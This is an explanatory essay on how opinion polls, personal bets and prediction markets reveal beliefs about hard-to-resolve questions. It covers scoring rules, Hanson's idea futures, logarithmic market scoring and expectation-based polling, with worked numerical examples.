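# Bets, prediction markets and opinion polls as ways to find out what people believe about hard-to-resolve questions

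## Polls, bets and prices, and what makes a question hard to resolve

An opinion poll asks a sample of people what they think, prefer or intend, and doesn't pay them for being right. In a bet, two people who disagree each put up money, and the one whose claim turns out true wins it all. A prediction market is an exchange where many people bet with one another by trading contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, much of it on sport (Pew Research Center, *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, 2026).

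Journalists now print poll results and market prices together. Two days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, reported a polling average of 51.4% for the Democrats and 43.2% for the Republicans alongside Kalshi prices of 92% for a Democratic House and 69% for a Democratic Senate. The polling figures are shares of voters, whereas the prices are chances of the Democrats winning each chamber.

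### Three questions a survey can ask

Most election pollsters measure intentions by asking some version of "If the election were held today, who would you vote for?" *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares that question with one that pollsters ask much less often, "Who do you think will win?" The second question measures expectations, so respondents can also draw on other information, such as how their friends and relatives plan to vote and how sure they are. The answers fitted a model in which each respondent had, in effect, polled twenty friends.

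The two questions can give quite different results from the same people. In the 2004 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, 49.2% of respondents intended to vote for George W. Bush and 67.9% expected him to win. The results can even point in opposite directions. *The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates* reports an experiment in Japan in which participants chose between profiles of candidates. They favoured women by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points when asked whom they preferred, and men by 3.1 points when asked who would win a seat in the lower house.

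Neither question shows how sure respondents are. The 67.9% who expected a Bush victory might have thought it nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. To find out, a survey has to ask "What is the probability that X wins?" In a forecasting survey, researchers ask this about a list of stated events and later score the answers against what happened. Economists were slow to ask for probabilities. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, notes that even the well-known panels of professional forecasters were asked only for a single best guess, though by then researchers had begun asking ordinary people for the probability that they would lose their job or die by a certain age.

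A probability of winning is easy to confuse with a share of the vote. In the 2026 Senate race in Maine, a poll had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while Polymarket traders put the chance of a Democratic win at 68%. These figures are compatible. The political scientist Brian Schaffner, interviewed for Tufts Now's *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling* (2026), said that a five-point lead across a number of polls can amount to something like an 80% chance of victory. Readers do not always make this conversion. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, people who saw only Emmanuel Macron's probability of winning raised their estimate of his vote share by nearly five points, compared with people who saw no forecast, while those who saw only a forecast of his vote share lowered their estimate by about as much.

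### From a bet to a price

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, an early proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, Hanson (1990) starts with a simple bet. John bets Mary $5 at even odds that it will rain on Monday, and a trusted friend holds the $10. In effect, John now owns a slip of paper worth $10 if it rains, and Mary owns one worth $10 if it does not. A bank could sell such pairs of slips for $10 without risk, because exactly one slip in each pair will pay out. The owners could then sell their slips to anyone. If the "rain" slip sells for $3.20, the going estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

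Today's exchanges use the same device with a $1 payout. People commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, because a trader who disagrees with the price expects to profit by trading. Suppose a trader believes that the event has a 70% chance and sees a price of 60 cents. She expects to gain 40 cents seven times in ten and lose 60 cents three times in ten, for an average profit of 28 − 18 = 10 cents per contract, so she buys. As she works through the cheapest offers, the price climbs. At 65 cents she still expects 5 cents per contract; at 70 she expects nothing and stops. Someone who thinks the chance is only 50% expects to profit by buying the "no" side for 40 cents. A guide to prediction markets on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a buyer who trusts a forecaster's 90% estimate and keeps buying as the price rises from 30 cents to 45, to 60 and on up to 90.

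That account assumes that a trader has enough money to move the price and isn't particularly afraid of losing it. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) state the second assumption explicitly, saying that price equals probability only if traders are risk-neutral. Risk-neutral traders care about the average gain and not the spread of possible results. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this assumption is reasonable for the small sums that most people stake.

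Someone must decide who won a bet. This decision is the resolution, and the resolution criteria are the written rules that set out what counts as the event, the date by which it must happen and whose word settles it. In 2003 an offshore exchange listed a contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, was out of his job by the end of August. On 31 July, when reports of an impending resignation surfaced, the price jumped to around 80. It then fell towards 50 during August because the reports had given no date. On 12 August Poindexter's letter of resignation named 29 August, and the price closed at 96. For most of that month traders were betting mainly on whether he would leave by the deadline, rather than on whether he would leave at all. A fixed date by which a question must be settled is called a time box.

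### Scoring a stated probability

A forecasting survey needs a way to grade its answers, and a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on its own. The usual measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. In the version now common for yes-or-no events, set out in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, so his scores run from 0 to 2.)

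The table shows why someone who believes 70% should report 70%. It gives the scores for several possible reports and the average score this person should expect from each.

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

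The pattern holds for any belief. If p is the belief and q the report, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Many sensible-looking rules don't make honesty the best strategy. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, Healy (2026) gives the example of a payment that rises in a straight line with the probability placed on what happened. Under that rule, someone who is 70% sure expects 58 cents on the dollar from an honest report and 70 cents from claiming certainty, so she should exaggerate. Brier wrote that under his score, a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Healy adds that when the score is turned into money, a person who dislikes risk may prefer a safer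 report nearer the middle. Experimenters deal with this by keeping the payments small or by paying in chances to win a prize.

The score depends on more than honesty. Brier worked through ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Someone who had said 30% every time, the correct frequency, would have scored 0.42 because they failed to distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

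### What makes a question hard to resolve

Bets and scores both depend on knowing the outcome. John and Mary can find out by looking out of the window. Other questions are harder to resolve, and it helps to separate the reasons because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the terms of a bet are unclear. If a few drops fall on one side of town before dawn, John and Mary will quarrel over whether it was "rain", even though both know exactly what the weather did. Commercial markets try to prevent this with detailed rules. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains that a Polymarket contract is decided by its named sources, end dates, edge cases and later clarifications, not by the market's title. A contract can also end in an "unknown" verdict with a 50–50 payout. Disputes over wording still occur. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market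 on Iran in which traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not meet the contract's wording. The price fell to near zero, and then the contract resolved the other way. The traders had understood the news but misjudged the ruling, which determined the payout.

Open disputes of this sort are uncommon. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counted formal challenges to the resolution of 1,634 out of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or about one in 320. This rate is a poor guide to how often vaguer questions would be disputed, because exchanges mostly list questions that are easy to settle, such as who won a match.

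Other questions have clear enough terms but may take decades or longer to answer. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries thought it impossible, he died in 1930, and geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s. Hanson, who tells the story as an argument for betting, also mentions the question of whether the universe is infinite, which could take centuries to settle. A deadline guarantees that a bet on such a question will end, but it changes the question. The answer to "Will geologists accept continental drift by 1940?" was no, so somebody who was certain that Wegener was right could still sensibly have bet on no.

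Some questions can never be settled by observation. Hanson's example is what someone had for breakfast ten years ago. The question is clear and has a true answer, but the evidence is gone. Hanson also lists religion, morals and the nature of consciousness as subjects on which opinions may never converge. On these, people disagree even about what would count as evidence. One remedy is to let judges declare a question too vague to decide, and to have bets count only if they do not. Hanson concedes that this fails when opinions never converge and it never becomes clear that they won't.

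A question can be hard to resolve for more than one reason. Astral Codex Ten gives "Will there be AGI in 2050?" as an example of a question too distant for traders to bother correcting a small error in the price. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is also loosely defined as a system that can match people at most intellectual work, so two people could examine the same machine in 2050 and disagree about whether it qualifies. Waiting until 2050 may not help at all in deciding whether the machine is conscious.

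### What a population believes, and what is true

People who compare polls with markets often confuse learning what a population believes with using people's beliefs as evidence of what is true. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told Undark in *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) that such comparisons set "a forecasting device" against "a preference-registering device". Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, said in the same article, "I never use prediction markets to try to understand public opinion".

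Manski's analysis gives that refusal some mathematical support. Suppose that traders spend their whole budgets, that rich and poor traders hold the same mix of beliefs, and that each buys "yes" if their own probability is above the price and "no" if it is below. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", and the pair costs $1. At a price of 75 cents, then, 75% of the money must be on "yes", so 75% of traders must believe that the chance is above 75%. If those traders are only just above 75% and the rest are at 0%, the average belief is about 56%. If they are entirely certain and the rest are just under 75%, the average is about 94%. Even under these favorable assumptions, the price is consistent with any average in that range, and it leaves out everyone who does not trade.

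The price can still be a good forecast. Hanson answers the worry that rich people would dominate by saying that "markets are not opinion polls" and that people who bet carelessly will lose their money. A poll, by contrast, can measure beliefs accurately and still be a poor guide to the truth. A careful survey of geologists in 1920 would have accurately reported what they believed about continental drift, but the prevailing view was wrong.

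After an election, the votes are counted within days or weeks, and anyone can check which forecast was closer. For hard-to-resolve questions, the answer comes late, is disputed, or never comes, and people disagree about what to do instead. Hanson and other advocates of betting would have people stake money on their claims and would appoint a judge to settle the bets. Manski and many survey researchers would ask people directly, using good samples and well-written questions, and perhaps rewarding accuracy. The designers of peer prediction would pay each person according to how their answer compares with other people's, so nobody needs to know the truth.

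## The case for making people bet

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey treated a probability as one person's degree of belief. The economist John Maynard Keynes had held that a probability is an objective relation between propositions, but Ramsey denied that anybody perceives such relations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019). Ramsey later described a belief as a "map by which we steer", so its strength ought to show in what the person does. He thought it was basically sound to measure that strength in the traditional way, by offering the person a bet and finding the lowest odds he will accept.

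The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar account in lectures in Paris in 1935, which became *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, calls the two definitions analogous. De Finetti added a test of whether a person's betting rates are consistent. Suppose a woman would pay 70 cents for a slip worth $1 if it rains and 40 cents for a slip worth $1 if it does not. Anyone could sell her both for $1.10, although the pair is certain to be worth $1. To rule out a sure loss of this kind, betting rates must obey the ordinary laws of probability.

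The odds people accept also depend on what they need. A farmer who gives drought a 30% chance might still pay 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if drought comes, because a dollar is worth more to her in a dry year. Hanson accepts that prices mix beliefs with attitudes to risk. He expects the distortion to be small unless people's beliefs are correlated with their interests outside the market and the sums involved approach their total wealth.

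### Hanson's proposal and Wegener's offer

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to define a person's beliefs, while Hanson wanted to reorganise science around them. In 1990 he complained that universities reward academics "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, so a scientist gains little from having backed an unpopular idea that is accepted decades later. Under his proposal, which he called idea futures, scientists would back their claims with at least token bets, journalists would report the odds as the current consensus, and funders would subsidise markets on the questions they cared about. According to Hanson's list of *Idea Futures Publications*, the journal *Social Epistemology* printed the proposal in 1995, along with responses from three professors.

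The idea of settling a scientific quarrel with a wager was already old. Around 1651, chemical physicians, barred by established physicians from teaching in British schools, challenged their rivals to take 200 or 500 poor patients from the hospitals and camps, divide them by lot and count the funerals on each side, for a stake of 300 florins. Hanson's modern example was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who could not interest academic meteorologists in his theory of weather cycles. Corbyn instead bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, making about 25 bets a month for six months and winning 80% of them. Hanson thought this had earned Corbyn a hearing. But he put the chance of such a run by luck at anywhere from one in 200 to one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were, so it is hard to tell how impressive Corbyn's record was.

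Hanson's main illustration is continental drift. He supposes that some of Alfred Wegener's peers probably found the theory plausible but decided that saying so in public would hurt their careers. In Hanson's alternative history, Wegener opens a market on his theory and appoints an official body of geologists to judge it in a century. He then offers a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, risking $1 to win $4. This is equivalent to paying 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if the theory is right, so it makes sense only if the theory has at least a 20% chance of being right.

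Hanson writes that critics "could not suppress Wegener merely by silence or ridicule" once he had made this offer. If they leave it alone, 20% stands as the public estimate, and a one-in-five chance of overturning geology would be a good reason to pay for more research. To lower the estimate, they have to bet against Wegener until the odds come closer to the "impossible" they have been proclaiming. A critic who really believes the theory has a 1% chance should be glad to do this, since he pays 80 cents for a contract he values at 99.

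If Wegener then buys more, the price rises again, and his critics must decide how much more to stake. Geologists who privately think he has a point can buy too, and so can anyone who finds new evidence before the news spreads. As the evidence turned in Wegener's favor, the price would have climbed, and his children could have sold his contracts at a profit without waiting for the judges to rule.

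This only works if people take notice of the price. If only a token stake supports the 20%, critics can dismiss it by saying that nobody serious has traded. Hanson says that people can recognize markets with little thought behind them because they are thin, meaning that small trades move the price a lot. He therefore also wants the press and policymakers to treat the odds as the consensus, and wants it to be polite to ask people who dispute them whether they have invested in proportion to their wealth and "the fuss they are making". Hanson acknowledges another problem, which is that the critic would have to wait a century for his 19 cents.

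### A tax on false statements

Before the 2012 presidential election, the television host Joe Scarborough called Nate Silver a partisan "joke" because Silver's statistical model gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the winner giving the money to the Red Cross, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The public editor of the New York Times, which hosted Silver's blog, rebuked him for offering the bet.

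The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), arguing that betting costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person. Someone who announces a 90% chance but privately thinks it is 50% would, at his announced odds, risk $90 to win $10 and expect to lose $40. Someone who really believes 90% would expect to break even. Being willto bet is therefore some evidence of sincerity.

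Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds implied by his model, pick the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to want either candidate to win. But the scheme does less for accuracy than Tabarrok supposes. If the side is random, Silver's average gain is zero whatever probability he announces, because his gain on one side would equal his loss on the other. Announcing his true belief only minimizes the swings in his pay, which matters to him only if he dislikes risk. If a critic can choose the side, Silver loses money on average by exaggerating. For example, if he believes Obama has an 80% chance and announces 90%, the critic can bet against Obama, and Silver expects to lose 10 cents on each $1 contract.

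Tabarrok also expects betting to reduce the supply of bullshit. In *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), he argues that it makes people think more carefully and speak more precisely. He quotes the blogger Adam Ozimek's observation that agreeing on the terms of a bet forces people to replace an attitude with a specific claim. As evidence that money changes what people say, he cites experiments in which Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about facts when correct answers could win them a prize (*Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, Marginal Revolution).

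His colleague Bryan Caplan regards betting as close to a duty. Writing for Econlib (2013), he says he wants a "bright line" between serious thinkers, who state their views clearly, and frivolous ones, who would fall silent if they had to bet. His "Bettor's Oath" includes a promise not to shame the loser of a bet, who deserves more honor than "the mass of men who live by loose and idle talk".

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, rejects this argument. He thinks people reveal their beliefs in how they invest, whom they marry and how they spend their time, and that a small personal bet is more like loyalty to a sports team. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that any portfolio is consistent with a wide range of views, and that most people hardly ever change their portfolios. He says Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but has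 kept the same financial strategy for years. Caplan argues that someone who wants to know what Cowen thinks about inflation should press him to bet on it.

That answers the point about portfolios better than the point about sport, since many fans will happily lose $10 backing their own team. Caplan's best reply is to look at records. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* he concedes that most single bets show little, but he had won 14 out of 14 and thinks such a run is very strong evidence of better judgment. The strength of that evidence depends on the odds of each bet. Fourteen straight wins would happen by chance about once in 16,000 attempts if every bet were a coin toss, but nearly one time in four if each bet had a 90% chance of winning.

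Refusing a bet reveals less than accepting one. Caplan calls a normal person who refuses "shifty as a weasel", but a reader of Econlib pointed out that someone who expected Mitt Romney to win in 2012 had good reason to refuse an even-money bet that September, because betting sites were offering better odds. Cowen also worries that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replies, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson would similarly excuse someone who offers an interesting idea to think about, but expect a bet from someone who insists that everyone else should agree.

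### Who trades, and what they gain by it

A prediction market offers several things that a bet between two pundits lacks. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, it gives people reasons to tell the truth and to look for information, and it provides a rule for combining their opinions.

Markets combine opinions very differently from polls. A pollster wants an answer from everyone in the sample, including those who have never thought about the question, while traders can stay out of a market. Hanson expects people to enter only markets where they think they have special insight or want insurance, and expects losses to remove many who overrate themselves. He says most people who play the commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year.

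Those who do trade can choose how much to stake. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, suggest that traders with a lot of valuable information make bigger bets and so move the price more, whereas someone who combines experts' opinions has to rely on how confident the experts say they are. Hanson (2006) makes the same argument in a letter to the *Wilson Quarterly*, writing that betting markets "emphasize the more accurate sources, whoever they are". But confident people are not always well informed, and a rich trader who knows little can outbid an expert with less money for a while. The argument relies on repeated betting to move money from the poorly informed to the well informed, and a question that arises once and takes thirty years to settle gives little opportunity for that.

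Trading also pays for research. In another of Hanson's stories, a foundation subsidises a market on whether the neutrino, a very light particle, has a mass above a certain level. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance of a mass that high is at most 0.1%, while the market price is 4%. It quietly bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%, then publishes its results and sells when the price reaches 0.7%. Hanson says it makes $400,000 from the trade. The laboratory would have to tie up something like $15 million to do this, because it pays about 97 cents for each contract and gains only two or three cents on it.

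Anyone who notices a mistake in the price has the same incentive, and Hanson thinks this protects markets against powerful people. *Idea Futures* tells the story of Pat, a graduate student who opens a market on his unfashionable physics theory. A senator notices the price and asks why no laboratory is pursuing the idea. Federal funding agencies want to avoid a confrontation, so they prod Pat's university into quietly betting against the theory, and the price falls from about 15% to 2%. The extra money attracts speculators, who hire students to redo the calculation. Experiments eventually show that Pat was right, and he makes $700,000 on a $20,000 investment. But even in this story, written to show the market at its best, the price stays between 1% and 6% for a year or more after the university steps in.

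Hanson also uses this incentive to argue that a market should predict at least as well as any poll. If polls predicted better than prices, traders could easily make money by trading on the polls, and their trades would move prices toward the polls' predictions.

Finally, traders can act anonymously, so they need not please their employers or colleagues. Hanson imagines a food company that wants to discredit evidence that peanut butter is dangerous. It can bet heavily against the evidence, but its employees know it is bluffing and can secretly bet the other way. Wegener's timid sympathisers could also have bet anonymously. But anonymity removes the public pledge that Tabarrok and Caplan value, because nobody can hold a pundit to a hidden bet. As a compromise, Hanson suggests letting traders commit in advance to revealing a trade on a set date, and counting only those trades towards their reputation.

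Nobody knows which of these effects matters most. Hahn and Tetlock say they have "some strong hunches" about why markets do well, and they find it puzzling that markets with small stakes also seem to work. If markets did well mainly because people fear losing money, those with small stakes should do much worse.

### Buying information when few people will trade

But in an ordinary market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so if people who know little stay out, well-informed traders have nobody to win from and little reason to take part. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in their chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, list how to attract uninformed traders among the main open questions about prediction markets. Fans fill this role in sports markets, but a market on an obscure scientific question may need a sponsor to put up money for traders to win.

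In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) shows how a sponsor can pay for forecasts while limiting the total cost. He starts with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, as with the Brier score. His rule pays a + b log(r), where r is the probability a person gave to the actual outcome and the sponsor chooses a and b. Hanson then lets anyone replace the current report with a new one. That person collects the payment due on the new report but must cover the payment due on the old one. The a's cancel, so someone who changes the probability from r₀ to r ends up with b × log(r/r₀), which is zero if they change nothing.

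Suppose that the sponsor sets b at 100, works in dollars and natural logarithms, and opens at 50%. A trader who moves the price to 80% gains 100 × ln(0.80/0.50), or $47.00, if the event happens. If it does not, she gets 100 × ln(0.20/0.50), which is a loss of $91.63. In market terms, she has paid about $91.60 for contracts that will pay out about $138.60 if the event happens. Her average price is 66 cents because each contract costs a little more than the one before. If she truly believes 80%, she expects to gain 0.8 × 47.00 − 0.2 × 91.63, or about $19.30. She would expect less from moving the price to any other figure:

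| She moves the price to | Gain if it happens | Loss if it does not | Expected gain, believing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18.23 | $22.31 | $10.12 |
| 70% | $33.65 | $51.08 | $16.70 |
| 80% | $47.00 | $91.63 | $19.27 |
| 90% | $58.78 | $160.94 | $14.83 |
| 95% | $64.19 | $230.26 | $5.30 |

She does not need anyone to take the other side. If a second trader thinks 80% is too high and moves the price back to 60%, he will lose $28.77 if the event happens and gain $69.31 if it does not. If the event happens, the sponsor then pays $47.00 − $28.77 = $18.23, the same as for a single move from 50% to 60%, because the total depends only on the opening and closing prices. The sponsor loses the most if traders push the price all the way to the right answer, which costs 100 × ln 2, or about $69.31, however many people take part.

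With a single trader, the method works like a forecasting survey that pays for accuracy. Hanson (2003) stresses in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that with many traders the same rule acts as an automated dealer, always ready to buy or sell. The logarithmic version of the rule also handles linked questions well. A bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday does not change the estimated chance of rain on Monday, and asking about every combination of days costs the sponsor no more than asking about each day separately.

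The choice of b determines how much information the sponsor buys. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect how important the question is. In the example, someone who could find out the answer for certain would earn close to the full $69.30. To make a $300,000 experiment worthwhile on a question that opens at 50%, the sponsor would have to set b at about 433,000. The post adds that there will be too few sponsors, because each pays for information that everyone else can read for free. The trader who believes the probability is 80% must risk $91.63 to win $47.00, so if she is poor or cautious, she may stop trading well before the price reaches 80%.

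### Claims that evidence can check

Hanson presents all this as something to test. In 1990 he claimed that betting markets would "predict at least as well as any other co-existing consensus mechanism", and in 2006 he wrote that they had done so in every field comparison up to then. The wider case for betting rests on several other claims that could be wrong.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
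|---|---|
| Having money at stake makes people report what they believe | The same kinds of people give the same answers with and without payment for accuracy |
| Letting people choose whether and how much to bet gives more weight to those who know more | A plain average of the traders' stated probabilities forecasts as well as the price |
| Prices absorb what other sources know | Polls or forecasting surveys on the same questions at the same time reliably beat the price |
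| Payment brings out new information | Larger subsidies do not make prices more accurate |
| Traders correct false prices | A price stays wrong long after one rich trader has pushed it there |
| Winning records reflect good judgment | Past winners do no better than other people on new bets |

Researchers can check the claim about sincerity without learning the right answers, but to compare the accuracy of prices and polls they need questions that have resolved. Most of those are about elections, sport and other events that end on a known date, unlike the dispute over continental drift.

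## The case for asking people directly

Christopher Wlezien uses prediction markets and told Undark that he is "a big fan" of them, but he and other political scientists who study polls object to treating a price as a substitute for a survey. Suppose a legislator wants to know how many of her constituents support a new tax. She has to ask a sample of them, because she can't learn this from the price of a contract that pays out if the tax passes. The tax might be popular but stuck in committee, or unpopular but certain to pass.

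Courtney Kennedy of Pew objects to where prediction markets get their data. Pollsters sample the public and weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, race and education, whereas a market weights people by the money they stake. In *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, a guide for journalists, Vincent points out that a small poll has a wide margin of error, which the pollster can calculate and publish, but a price in a market with few traders looks as precise as any other.

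Survey researchers also argue that election markets get much of their information from polls. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, told Croucher that he sees prices as reflecting how bettors interpret the polls and other clues, such as early voting. Wlezien and his colleague Robert Erikson, who studied betting on presidential elections back to 1880, found that once scientific polling had begun, election-eve prices added no predictive information beyond the polls.

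Hanson could accept most of this. He thinks prices should do at least as well as polls because he expects traders to use the polls. But somebody has to pay for those polls, which traders read for free once they are published. If newspapers stopped commissioning them because a price was available, traders would lose much of the information they use to set the price.

### Turning many answers into one forecast

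Some forecasting researchers make the bolder claim that surveys can also do what prediction markets do. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Pavel Atanasov belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. Volunteers answered questions such as "Will China seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal before 1 January 2014?" In the team's forecasting surveys, which it called prediction polls, each person gave a probability, could revise it later, and received a Brier score once the question resolved. Forecasters did not need to find anyone to trade with, and Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes the process as "essentially betting against himself".

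A simple average of survey answers loses much of what people know. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or surveys. The market price beat the simple average of the survey answers in both seasons of the tournament. Surveys in which people worked in teams beat the price only after the researchers had weighted and adjusted the answers. Researchers have to calculate these adjustments for a survey, but a market makes some of them automatically, since traders with fresh news move the price at once and successful traders end up with more money to bet.

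In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues measured how much each step helps. They had 535 volunteers trade on 113 geopolitical questions and state a probability each time they placed an order. Volunteers who took part in at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card, whatever their results, so nobody earned more money by stating an accurate probability.

The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and many of the answers were out of date, so the researchers first kept only the most recent 20%. They then gave each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1, with higher weights for better Brier scores on questions that had already resolved, and raised these weights to the fourth power. The best forecaster's weight stayed at 1, while a weight of 0.5 fell to 0.0625.

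Finally, they pushed the weighted average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. If p is the average, the adjusted forecast is p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a). They set a at 2, so an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

| Average of the answers | Forecast with a = 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

There are two reasons to announce 84% when the crowd's average is 70%. First, mistakes tend to pull answers towards the middle of the scale, because somebody who ought to say 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Second, people don't know what the rest of the crowd knows. Suppose that two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but a person who had both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, which is 84%.

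With a = 2, the formula treats the crowd as if it had two independent pieces of information. If both forecasters had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%, and the formula would overshoot. The best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Dana and colleagues chose theirs using a previous year's data, but their forecasts were still slightly overconfident in the second half of the time each question was open.

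The table shows the average score after each step. It uses Brier's original scale, on which always answering 50% earns 0.5.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all the answers | 0.283 |
| Keep only the newest 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weight people by their records | 0.217 |
| Also push the average away from 50% | 0.210 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping old answers and giving more weight to people with good records. Extremizing added little. The market price scored 0.227 on the same questions, and the difference from the polls' 0.210 could be due to chance.

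These forecasters were not typical survey respondents. They had all taken about two hours of tests to qualify, 70% had postgraduate training, and they were competing for places on a leaderboard and in an elite group of "superforecasters". Dana and colleagues warn that stated beliefs may be less reliable when people are unmotivated or have a reason to mislead.

The method also needs questions that have already resolved, because it sets the weights from past scores and *a* from past data. A researcher who wants a forecast for 2050 can weight people by their scores on this year's questions, but must assume that the same people are good at both kinds of question.

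### Asking who will win

Pollsters can instead ask their usual sample of ordinary people, "Who do you think will win?" The best evidence for this question comes from Rothschild and Wolfers, who compared it with the question of how people intend to vote, using 345 state races in presidential elections from 1952 to 2008. The candidate whom most respondents expected to win the state did so in 279 races (81%), while the candidate whom most intended to vote for won in 239 (69%). The same respondents answered both questions, so differences between samples could not explain the result. In 76 races the expected winner was not the candidate most respondents intended to vote for, and the expected winner won about three-quarters of those.

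The small size of the state samples, 38 people on average, helps to explain the result. Suppose the Democrat is going to win 54% of a state's vote. A pollster who asks 38 randomly chosen voters how they will vote has only about a 69% chance of finding the Democrat ahead, because small samples vary so much. Now suppose that each respondent also knows how ten other randomly chosen people plan to vote, and expects the Democrat to win if most of these eleven votes, including her own, are for him. About 60% of respondents will then expect a Democratic win. A 60–40 split is much easier to detect than a 54–46 split, so asking the same 38 people who they expect to win gives the pollster about a 91% chance of getting the right winner. In effect, their answers reflect the voting plans of 418 people, though each respondent names only the likely winner.

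Rothschild and Wolfers estimated the figure of eleven from how sharply expectations rose with the actual margin of victory. They reckon that a respondent would need to know how about twenty friends plan to vote to learn as much as she would from eleven random voters, because friends tend to vote alike.

This assumes that respondents know different things. If all 38 had taken their answer from the same newspaper poll, their answers would only have reproduced that poll's result. Gelman objects in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024) that the question invites people to repeat what they have seen in the news. Rothschild and Wolfers have a good reply for the period they studied. Respondents in the same state often disagreed about who would win, especially in close races, whereas almost all of them would have named the same winner if they had relied mainly on shared news. The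 model also attributes little of the variation to shared information. But their data end in 2008, and voters now see market prices and far more polling averages.

Another worry is wishful thinking, since 71% of respondents expected their own candidate to carry the state. Some of this would happen even if everybody reasoned well, because a voter who counts herself among the eleven people she judges by tips the balance slightly towards her own side. In a tied race, this alone would lead 63% of people to expect their candidate to win. A fuller version of the model explains about half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' expectations. Rothschild and Wolfers could also correct for each party's usual optimism, and say they got accurate forecasts from samples made up entirely of one party's voters. That would help pollsters when one side's supporters are less willing to answer.

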